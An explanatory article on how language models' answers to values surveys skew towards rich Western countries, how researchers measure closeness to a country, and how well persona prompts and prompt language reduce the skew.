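# Cultural persona prompting and prompt language as fixes for Western skew in language models

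## What is the Western skew, and what are the two proposed fixes?

International surveys show that people in different countries give very different answers to questions about religion, family, authority and right and wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will answer the same questions. When researchers ask a model these questions without mentioning any country, its answers tend to be closer to those from a few rich, mostly Western countries than to those from elsewhere. This tendency is called the Western skew. Researchers have proposed two fixes that change only the prompt, the text that the user sends to the model. The user can tell the model to answer as a person from a particular country, or can write the question in that country's language.

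The gap can be wide, as answers to one World Values Survey question show. Respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares the national averages with the answers ten models gave between November 2024 and April 2025.

| Country | People's average | Models' average for that country |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9.03 | 9.98 |
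| Germany | 7.86 | 9.97 |
| Japan | 6.71 | 9.30 |
| United States | 6.50 | 9.93 |
| Brazil | 4.95 | 9.85 |
| India | 2.74 | 8.17 |
| Russia | 2.60 | 8.21 |
| China | 2.32 | 8.39 |
| Turkey | 2.08 | 7.87 |
| Iran | 1.60 | 7.75 |

The right-hand column averages over prompts that used the country's language, its name or both, so it already includes any effect of the two fixes. Default answers, which a model gives when the prompt names no country or culture, varied even less. When only the prompt language changed, the models' answers had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.10 across languages, compared with 0.59 for the human populations. The skew appears on questions where countries disagree, but not on the importance of family, which the models and people nearly everywhere rate very high.

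### The surveys behind the comparison

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981 and runs in waves of about five years. Academic teams interview representative samples in each country, face to face or by telephone. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 294 questions. The European Values Study uses the same values questions in Europe, and researchers merge the two data sets into the Integrated Values Surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses merged data for 112 countries and territories, 95 of them from WVS waves since 2005.

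The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed these surveys into a cultural map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Societies near the secular end put less weight on religion, authority and the traditional family, and accept divorce, abortion and euthanasia more readily.

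Ten survey items determine a country's place on the map. Eight are single questions, on happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are short indices, one of political priorities and one of the qualities that people want children to learn. Researchers standardise each country's average answers and then run a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which countries differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rescale the first two components (PC1 and PC2) to match the published map:

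x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular values. The same calculation places a model on the map among the countries, but it needs all ten of the model's answers. Two of the twelve models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested refused at least one question, so they have no position.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede took a different route. His Values Survey Module (VSM) grew out of survey data from employees of a large international company, and people still use it mostly in business settings. Its 24 questions, each with a five-point scale, yield scores on six dimensions. Individualism is one; another is power distance, the degree to which people accept an unequal distribution of power. Each dimension combines four questions. For individualism the formula is

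IDV = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 25 × (Q9 − Q6) + C

where each Q is the average answer to the question with that number. Question 1, for instance, asks how important it is that an ideal job leave enough time for personal or home life. An answer of 1 means "of utmost importance", so a population that prizes its free time has a low Q1 and a higher individualism score. The constant C causes trouble for anyone testing a model, because the public country scores include it and Hofstede's data do not reveal its value. Researchers can check whether a model's answers put countries in the right order, but they cannot compare the scores themselves. The module also asks how often the respondent feels nervous or tense, which is an odd thing to ask a language model.

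All of these instruments treat a country as a culture and reduce it to an average. They are also a few years old. Most of the seventh-wave WVS interviews took place between 2018 and 2020, and attitudes on some of these topics change quickly.

### What "Western" covers

Studies of the skew often use the label WEIRD, which stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The five properties do not always occur together. According to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina meet WEIRD criteria but are not Western under Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations.

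In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which covers eleven countries, the models' answers matched those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan far better than those of people in the other seven. Japan is not a Western country, but its respondents' answers correlate strongly with German ones and only slightly less with Dutch and American ones, which likely explains why it belongs to this group. "Rich and secular" would describe the group about as well as "Western" does. These four countries are the closest matches only among the eleven studied.

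The developer's home country made little difference. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the European model Mistral showed the same pattern as the American models. Nguyen and Ahmad found something similar on the cultural map, where all ten models they could place, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. The models agreed much less on secularism, the vertical axis, where they ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for a small Qwen model. The exact coordinates are not very reliable, because changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

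Western countries also differ from one another. On the WVS question about the importance of religion, where 1 means very important and 4 not at all important, Americans average 2.30, which is closer to the Russian average (2.46) than to the Dutch (3.17). The models' answers are sometimes more extreme than those of any country they supposedly resemble. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, 98% of their answers put protecting the environment ahead of economic growth, while more than half of American and Japanese respondents chose the economy. A Western skew means only that a model's answers are closer to those of Western countries than to those of other countries, so the model can still be a poor guide to what Americans think.

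Models from 2026 still show the Western skew. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the cultural map. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) used personal dilemmas instead of survey items and compared 840 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini with the seventh wave of the WVS. All three models were more individualist than the survey data, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the only one of ten countries for which the models were less individualist than the survey data, and their answers reflected an old stereotype of Japan more than what Japanese people now tell interviewers.

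### Where the skew might come from

Work on the problem goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarize texts that took a clear moral or political position, from several countries and in several languages. A good summary keeps the position of the original. GPT-3 turned a section of Australia's firearms act into a warning about lost liberty, and a speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees into a call to limit immigration. Its summaries of a United Nations text on women's right to make their own reproductive choices leaned against abortion.

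The team then looked up each topic in the WVS and opinion polls. Many of the changes moved towards majority American opinion. For example, when asked to choose between freedom and security, 69.5% of Americans chose freedom, compared with 51.2% of Australians. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) later defined the "accent" as the model's "normative centre of gravity".

This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers chose the texts themselves, ran each test only three to five times and judged the results by reading them. Almost every batch contained at least one summary with an altered value, but some of those look like plain misreading. For example, GPT-3 summarised a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape, which does not reflect majority opinion in America or any other country.

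Johnson and colleagues attributed the skew to GPT-3's training text, which was over 93% English. French came next, at 1.8%. At the time, English made up about 45% of the internet and was the first language of about 5% of the world's people. The training text was clearly lopsided, but it is harder to show that this causes the skew, because developers now disclose little about their data. A clean test would train two otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages, and none of these studies does that.

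The indirect checks on the training-text explanation are inconclusive. Meta tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet *LLMs and Cultural Values* found its answers closer to those of people in the Netherlands and Japan than in India and Brazil. The Chinese models in the self-expression half of the map also seem to count against the explanation, though a Chinese developer may well train on a great deal of English. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, might have been more informative, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map because it was one of the two models that refused questions.

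Human feedback is the other main suspected cause. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. If the raters share an outlook, the model may adopt it. Tao and colleagues noticed a substantial shift towards secular values with GPT-3.5-turbo, the first model in their series to use this method, but they only speculated that the two were linked. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rozado in which chat models leaned left on political tests while their base versions stayed comparatively neutral.

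The answers also differ in content. GPT-3's summaries drifted towards gun rights and against abortion and immigration, whereas the later models in the table above are more liberal than the American public. Extra rounds of training after the base model are an obvious possible cause, but the two studies used such different methods that the comparison is only a rough hint.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) comes closest to an actual test. It compares base models with their finished versions in seven model families and measures how favourably each one treats different countries. In six of the seven, further training widened the differences between countries. For Qwen, the spread grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Models from all three Western developers became less favourable to China, while models from three of the four Chinese developers became more favourable to it. This is good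 evidence that further training can give a model national preferences. The finding is harder to apply to values surveys, where Chinese models answer much like Western ones. If each developer's training simply imprinted the outlook of its own country, their answers should differ.

Developers' choices are another possible cause, which overlaps with the feedback explanation because developers decide who rates the answers and by what standard. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a 2021 OpenAI project that tuned GPT-3 on a small set of texts about sensitive topics. Its evaluators were 74% white, and 77% were aged 25 to 44. None of these studies isolates how much such choices contribute. The last possible cause is that many researchers ask their questions in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* provides some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the same four countries still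 ranked highest when the prompts were in other languages.

### The two fixes and what they assume

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person from a named country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses the wording "Reply from the perspective of an American person", changing the nationality as needed. Tao and colleagues tell the model that it is an average human being born and living in the country. They tried this wording for 107 countries and territories.

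Persona prompting assumes that the model already knows how people in the named country answer. Abels and colleagues explain that the model learned during training which values go with which groups, and that the prompt brings those associations out. How plausible this is depends on where the skew comes from. If the model gained broad knowledge from its training text and human feedback then made Western answers the default, naming a country might be enough to bring out that knowledge. If the training text included little written by Iranians or Ghanaians themselves, there may be less to bring out, and what the model has learned about them may come largely from outsiders.

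The other fix is to change the prompt language, which is the language of the question and instructions. The prompt need not mention any country. A user who wants German answers would type "Wie wichtig ist Religion in Ihrem Leben?" instead of "How important is religion in your life?" Tao and colleagues give the example of "asking a question in Korean to elicit Korean cultural values".

Prompting in the user's language assumes that a language carries the values of its speakers. This is partly true. Johnson and colleagues cite the Australian habit of cutting down "tall poppies", people who rise too far above the rest, and the Japanese proverb that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down. A model trained on text by Japanese writers has encountered the proverb in the settings where people use it. But Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and English are each spoken in many countries with different values,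 so the language alone doesn't identify which one the user has in mind. In 2024, Kharchenko and colleagues raised a more basic problem, which *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes up, that models may store their knowledge of other cultures in English. If so, prompting in Korean would be the wrong way to draw out a model's knowledge of Korea.

The first tests of prompt language gave conflicting results, according to *LLMs and Cultural Values*. In 2023, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had three multilingual models, older and smaller than GPT-3, fill in blanks in sentences based on the WVS and the VSM, for instance by choosing between "important" and "unimportant". The answers varied across the 13 languages tested, but the variation didn't match the surveys. The same year, Cao and colleagues put Hofstede's questions to an early version of ChatGPT. Its answers fitted American culture best overall, but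 they generally came closer to another country's scores when the question was in that country's language.

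## How is a model's closeness to a country measured?

Researchers commonly measure a model's closeness to a country in three ways: the straight-line distance between the two on the cultural map, the correlation between the model's answers and the country's survey averages, and directional alignment, which is how much the gap shrinks when the prompt changes. Studies that put the same survey questions to the same model can disagree about how close it is to Egypt or Japan if they use different measures.

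### Distance on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues start with 393,536 records of individual answers from the Integrated Values Surveys. They calculate each respondent's position on the map and average the positions within each country. Then they put the ten map questions to the model and treat it as one more respondent. From each of its answers they subtract the human average, and they divide the result by the human standard deviation. Applying the same weights and rescaling as for people gives the model an x and a y. Its distance from a country is

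d = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

A model that lies 1.2 units further towards self-expression than a country, and 1.6 units further towards secular values, is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.0 units away. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. With a persona prompt, the model gets a separate point for each country, and the distance is measured from that point to the country's own. To reduce the influence of wording, Tao and colleagues averaged the coordinates over ten versions of the instruction, which replaced "average human being" with "typical person", "world citizen" or a similar phrase.

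The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model and a country can be close on the map and still give quite different answers. Errors can also cancel out. Belief in God's importance and national pride both count towards the traditional end of the vertical axis, so a model that understates the first and overstates the second may still have the right position. Distance also doesn't show the direction of an error, so a distance of 2.0 units could mean that the model is too secular or too traditional.

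### Correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. *LLMs and Cultural Values* uses it in two ways. The first takes a single question, prompts the model for each of eleven countries, and correlates the model's answers with the national averages. A high value means the model changes its answer in the right direction when the country changes. The second takes a single country and correlates the model's answers to 23 WVS questions with that country's averages, after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1. A high value here means the model's overall pattern of answers resembles the country's.

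A model that gave the same answers whatever the prompt might match the Dutch pattern very well across questions but have no score across countries, because a correlation with a constant is undefined. The correlation was undefined for some models and questions, so the researchers had to leave those cells of their tables blank.

The correlation also depends on which questions are included. The study used 39 WVS questions but dropped 16 from this analysis, mostly because people's and models' answers to them hardly vary. Keeping the question on the importance of family would probably have raised the correlation with every country, since nearly everyone gives the same answer.

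The main weakness of correlation is that it doesn't reflect differences in level or spread. In the previous section's table of answers about homosexuality, the two columns correlate at 0.92, so the models put the ten countries in nearly the right order. But the models' answers are on average 4.3 points too high on a ten-point scale, and they span only 2.2 points, compared with 7.4 for people.

A made-up example with three countries shows how much the measures can differ. The average gap is the mean absolute difference between the model's answer and the national average.

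| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 5 | 8 | | |
| Model A | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | undefined | 2.0 |
| Model C | 4 | 3 | 8 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

Model A ranks the countries perfectly but places them too close together and too high. Model B gives every country the same answer, yet it is closer to them on average. Model C puts X and Y in the wrong order but has the smallest average gap of the three. A is better for finding out which country is more permissive, and C is better for estimating a country's average. A fourth model that answered 1, 5 and 9 would also have a perfect correlation, although it would exaggerate the differences between the countries.

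### Directional alignment

A persona prompt is supposed to improve on the default answer, so it makes sense to measure the improvement directly. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did this for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS and 13 combinations of language and country. Their formula is

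directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

B is the model's default answer in English, R is its answer after the prompt changes, and H is the distribution of human answers, the share of survey respondents who chose each option. The distance d runs from 0 to 1. A positive result means the new prompt brought the model's answer closer to the human answers.

For each country, the study compares the model only with respondents who took the survey in the language of the prompt, so "Canada" here means Canadians who took it in French. When the prompt changes the language without naming a country, the study compares the model with everyone who took the survey in that language, wherever they live.

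For questions with ordered options, d is the normalised Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. When the model gives one answer, d is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers, divided by the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other.

Suppose that in some country 60% of people call religion very important, 25% rather important, 10% not very important and 5% not at all important. The model's default answer is "not very important". That is two steps from 60% of the population and one step from 30%, an average distance of 1.5 steps. The scale is three steps long, so the gap is 1.5 / 3 = 0.50. If a persona prompt changes the answer to "rather important", the average distance falls to 0.8 steps and the gap to 0.27. Directional alignment is 0.50 − 0.27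 = 0.23.

For questions whose options have no natural order, Wedgwood and colleagues use total variation distance, which for a single answer is the share of people who chose something else.

They also report the size of the shift, d(R, B), because an answer can change a lot without getting closer to the country's. When only the prompt language changed, GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.137 on average, but directional alignment was −0.005. Wedgwood and colleagues placed 88 of the questions on ten axes, such as religiosity and institutional trust, to see which way the answers move. On each axis, they compared the model's position with the average human position.

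### Why a single answer cannot reach zero

When people in a country disagree on a question, a model that gives a single answer can't match all of them, so the gap can't be zero. If 60% of a country says "yes" and 40% says "no", a model that answers "yes" differs from 40% of the population and has a gap of 0.4. That is the smallest possible gap, since answering "no" would give 0.6. In the religion example, the smallest possible gap is 0.20, which the model would reach by answering "very important".

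The floor is highest where opinion is most divided. If half of a population chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half chooses 10, every possible answer has a gap of exactly 0.5. But a comparison of averages would make a model that answered 5 or 6 look nearly perfect, even though nobody in the country holds that view.

In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, the average gaps after the prompt changed were between 0.27 and 0.35. Some of this gap is disagreement among people, which no prompt could remove, so the figures are not error rates.

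The floor also limits how much a prompt can improve a model's closeness to a country. On the 60–40 question, a model whose default is "no" can gain at most 0.2. A model whose default is "yes" can gain nothing, and loses 0.2 if the persona prompt makes it switch. Directional alignment therefore tends to give higher scores to countries whose majority disagrees with the default. A low score for the United States may partly mean that the default was already nearly as close as a single answer can get.

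A model could in principle get below the floor by answering "yes" in 60% of repeated trials, but current practice makes this unlikely. Tao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt 12 times with varying settings, and on average 87% of the replies matched the most common one.

### The constant in Hofstede's scores

Studies that use Hofstede's Values Survey Module also have to deal with the unpublished constant in its country scores. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, reproduce the formulas in the module's manual. The one for individualism is

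IDV = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + C

Both differences have a weight of 35. The previous section incorrectly gave 25 for the second one. Researchers choose C, usually to bring the scores into a convenient range.

Suppose a model answers as an American, with Q4 − Q1 = 0.5 and Q9 − Q6 = 0.3. Its score is 35 × 0.8 + C, or 28 + C. Hofstede's score for the United States is 91, so the model's score is 63 points too low if C is 0, exactly right if C is 63, and 37 points too high if C is 100. Neither the model's answers nor the published table gives a reason to choose one value of C over another, so the distance between the two scores has no meaning.

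Now the same model answers as a Saudi, with differences of −0.7 and −0.5, and scores −42 + C. Subtracting the American score gives

(−42 + C) − (28 + C) = −70

whatever C is. Hofstede's scores are 25 for Saudi Arabia and 91 for the United States, a difference of −66, and the constant in the published scores cancels in the same way. The −70 and the −66 can be compared.

Subtraction leaves some problems unsolved. Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page restricts the questionnaire to samples "matched for everything but culture" and says it can't be used for a single country. The published Saudi and American scores come from different respondents, periods and versions of the survey. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) add that published country data come from the original module, while researchers usually ask models the questions from a revised version.

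Researchers have tried several ways to get around the constant. *LLMs and Cultural Values* sets it to zero and calculates correlations across countries for each dimension separately. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) rescales the models' scores to run from 0 to 100, like the published ones. This makes the scores look comparable but doesn't recover the constant. If the lowest country becomes 0 and the highest 100, a model whose country scores all fall within ten points of each other will look the same as one whose scores span a hundred.

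*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) compares only the order of the countries on each dimension, so reversing two countries counts the same whether their scores are close or far apart. Saudi Arabia and the United States score 60 and 62 on masculinity, so a model that reverses them has made a trivial mistake, whereas reversing them on individualism would be a serious one.

Asseri and Asseri instead treat the Saudi–American differences on all six dimensions as an arrow, and compare the model's arrow, **m**, with Hofstede's, **h**. They calculate two numbers:

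share = (**m** · **h**) / |**h**|²

discrepancy = |**m** − **h**| / |**h**|

The share is how far the model moves in the direction of the published difference. The discrepancy also includes movement in other directions. A discrepancy of 0% means the two arrows are identical, and a model that made no distinction between Saudis and Americans would score 100%.

They applied both measures to JEV, a model from September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer option and generates no text. In English, JEV did well on the share (87%) but poorly on the discrepancy (62%). The largest error was on long-term orientation, where JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points above the American score. In Arabic, JEV did worse on the share, which fell to 62%, but about the same on the discrepancy, which stayed at about 60%.

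### Refusals and other missing answers

All of these measures need an answer to score, and models don't always give one. *LLMs and Cultural Values* obtained a valid reply, meaning one that the researchers could match to a number on the scale, for 93.5% of 307,824 prompts. The remainder included refusals, misread questions and clear opinions that fitted none of the options. The rate depended heavily on the model and the language. These are the percentages of valid replies when the prompt was in the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human":

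| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | Hindi | Russian | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 95.6 | 42.3 | 100 | 37.6 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 78.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 83.3 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Qwen | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

There is no simple pattern by language. GPT-3.5 answered every question in Hindi and barely a third of them in Russian.

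A valid number can also be meaningless. When asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important), explaining that an AI doesn't need any. Both replies count as valid. If they were equally common, the average would be 2.5, a lukewarm view of leisure that appears in neither reply. The researchers found the same pattern in other models and left prompts with no stated perspective out of their main analysis. They therefore compare the persona prompts with a prompt that tells the model to answer as a human.

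Dropping missing replies can bias a score because models don't skip questions at random. Suppose a model has a gap of 0.2 on eight ordinary questions and 0.8 on two about sexual morality. Its average gap is 0.32. If it refuses those two and the researchers drop them, the average falls to 0.20, and the model appears to have improved only because it answered fewer questions. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the question about pride in one's country had the fewest valid replies, followed by the one about abortion.

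A few refusals can remove a country from the results. Tao and colleagues recorded only 32, all from GPT-3.5-turbo and all about homosexuality or abortion. A position on the map requires all ten answers, so these refusals left the model with no result for Libya under the persona prompt. Libya was the second most distant country from the model's default answers, so testing the prompt there would have been among the most informative tests.

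Newer models still leave some questions without a usable answer. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, the proportion of questions with a usable answer ranged from 79.0% to 99.7%, depending on the model and prompt. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly ever refused. Claude refused rarely, and mostly in Arabic. Gemini refused far more often, especially in Arabic and, to a lesser extent, in Russian and Hindi.

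The missing answers may even determine which model ranks first. Under the forecasting prompt, which asks the model to predict how a person from the country would answer, Gemini's directional alignment was 0.075 and GPT-5.4's was 0.073. But Gemini gave usable answers to only 79.0% of the questions, and GPT-5.4 to 96.7%. If the prompt brought no improvement on the questions without usable answers, Gemini's score would fall to about 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071. Nobody knows whether that assumption is right, but it is no less plausible than assuming that the missing answers would have resembled the rest.

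Filling the gaps with a neutral value is no better. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a 3 out of 5 to VSM questions that the model wouldn't answer. This allows every dimension to be calculated, but it pulls the model's scores towards the middle of the scale on questions where the model expressed no view.

The human data also have gaps, often in the same places. The seventh-wave WVS did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, sex before marriage, prostitution or casual sex, and it did not ask Iranians about the last two. A correlation across questions for Egypt can therefore use at most 19 of the 23 questions, and it leaves out several on which the models' permissive answers would probably have been furthest from Egyptian opinion. Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are missing from the map that Tao and colleagues calculated, because the surveys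 lack valid answers to at least one of the ten questions in those countries.

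## Does answering "as a person from" a country bring a model closer to that country?

On average it does, and the improvement is large for some countries, but for others the same instruction makes the answers much worse. The best-known evidence of both effects comes from a study by Tao and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, which argued for persona prompts under the name "cultural prompting". They cite one earlier test, in which GPT-3 still misrepresented local values in a sample of five countries. Their own test covered 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024.

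### The test of 107 countries

The persona prompt kept the default prompt's question, answer scale and request not to give reasons, and differed only in describing the respondent as born and living in a particular country. Combining 107 places, ten questions and ten wordings gave 10,700 English persona prompts for each model except GPT-3, which received only one of the wordings because OpenAI discontinued it before the researchers could try the others.

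When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest on the cultural map to Finland, followed by Andorra (0.21 units away) and the Netherlands (0.45). It was furthest from Jordan, followed by Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Jordan was also the most distant country for GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo.

The persona prompt reduced the average distance for all five models:

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, persona prompt | Reduction | Countries that got closer |
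|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

Persona prompting brought a big improvement with GPT-4 but helped the two older models much less. GPT-3.5-turbo with a persona prompt was still further from the countries, on average, than GPT-4o without one. With a persona prompt, GPT-4o's average distance was still a considerable 1.57, which Tao and colleagues compare to the distance between its default position and Uruguay. Newer models have since superseded all five, so these figures are historical.

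### Jordan and Finland

The method worked best for Jordan. When the prompt said that the respondent was born and living there, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Jordan lies on the outer edge of the map, so a model that merely became "less Western" would probably have stopped somewhere in the middle. The result therefore supports the assumption behind persona prompts, that the model has already learned how people in the country answer and needs only a cue to answer as they do.

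Persona prompting had the opposite effect for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 units from Finland, but the distance grew to 2.43 when the prompt said that the respondent was Finnish. With persona prompts, GPT-4o matched Jordan far better than it matched Finland.

These are the five places where the persona prompt did the most damage:

| | No country named | Persona prompt | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
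| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | 2.23 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | 2.13 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | 2.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | 1.54 |

Four of the five countries were already close to the default, so a persona prompt could bring the model only slightly closer to them. Finland's distance could fall by at most 0.20 but could rise by any amount. Wedgwood and colleagues found that newer models also have trouble with Great Britain, Canada and the United States, which need only a small and selective adjustment.

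Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation. GPT-4o's default answers were about an average distance from Taiwan (2.40), so the persona prompt could have brought them much closer. Instead, it moved them further away, almost as far as the default answers were from Ghana.

Persona prompting brought GPT-4o no closer to 31 of the 107 places. Taiwan's increase in distance was the fifth largest, so the distance to the 26 places ranked below it grew by at most 1.54 units.

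### How many countries improve, and by how much

The share of countries a model moves closer to and the average reduction in distance can rank models in opposite orders. Persona prompting moved GPT-3 closer to 86 of 107 countries but reduced its mean distance by only 0.28 units. It moved GPT-4o closer to only 76 countries but reduced its mean distance by 0.85 units. Among the five models, GPT-3 ranks second by share of countries and last by average reduction.

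The share counts every improvement equally, whether it is 0.01 units or Jordan's 3.74. Imagine two models tested on four countries. The first gets 0.1 units closer to three countries and stays where it was on the fourth, so its share is 75% and its mean improvement is 0.075. The second gets 3 units closer to two countries and 1 unit further from the other two, so its share is only 50% but its mean improvement is 1.0. The second model is better on average, but people in the two countries it moved away from would be better off with the first.

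A lower mean distance doesn't necessarily show that the model knows anything about particular countries. The models' default positions lie well towards the self-expression side of the map, far from most countries, so the mean would fall even if a persona prompt moved the model to the same central point whatever country it named. One way to check for this is to compare the spread of the model's country positions with that of the real ones, as *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) does for 40 countries. Jordan's result shows that GPT-4o did more than move to the centre, at least in that case.

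Tao and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for all five models, including GPT-3 with its small improvement, but this doesn't settle the matter either. A p-value that low means a reduction this consistent across countries is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the reduction is. The test also treats each country as a separate piece of evidence, although all 107 default distances are measured from the same point on the map, so even a slight error in that point would affect all of them. For GPT-3, that point is based on ten answers to a single wording.

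### How steady the positions are

When Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions to GPT-4o again in May 2026, its default position was (3.66, 0.18), 0.45 units from the reference position of (3.35, 0.50) that they took from Tao and colleagues. That is good agreement for a separate study nearly two years later, but a difference of this size can change a country's default distance by up to 0.45, more than GPT-3's average improvement.

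Nguyen and Ahmad did not test country personas, but they measured how much a model's answers vary when nothing about culture changes in the prompt. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random seeds. σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings in three tones, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

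This happened for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier overall, but it changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings of the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable.

The ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries, so a high value doesn't mean that the effect of a persona prompt is noise. Jordan's improvement of 3.74 units is well above 2.4, the largest shift that a change of tone produced in any model. Finland's loss of 2.23 is just below that, but Tao and colleagues kept the tone neutral and averaged over ten wordings, so phrasing is less likely to explain it. However, a country's distance may shift by a few tenths of a unit for reasons unrelated to naming it in the prompt, and the share of countries improved includes every such case.

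### Newer models on the same map

The closest repetition is *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), by Eren, Cook and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They followed the same procedure with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their persona prompt was even plainer, with just one sentence of the form "You are a citizen of X" before the question.

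| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, "You are a citizen of X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

The average distance fell for every model, so the 2024 result wasn't limited to OpenAI's closed systems. But there is little sign of progress since then. Four of the five models ended up 1.69 to 2.01 units from the average country, compared with 1.57 to 1.77 for the three GPT-4 models, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. The exception is Llama 3.3, which did better than any other model in either study. Meta released it in December 2024, before the other four, which date from 2025.

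A larger model didn't help either. GPT-OSS-120B has about six times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-20B. The persona prompt reduced its distance from the average country by a larger percentage, but only because its default answers were further away. With the prompt, it was still slightly further away than GPT-OSS-20B, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Eren and colleagues don't report what share of countries got closer with this prompt, so any of these averages could hide a country that, like Finland, didn't. They also used software to search for better instructions. The instructions it found brought four of the models closer still, but none worked better than the plain sentence for Llama 3.3.

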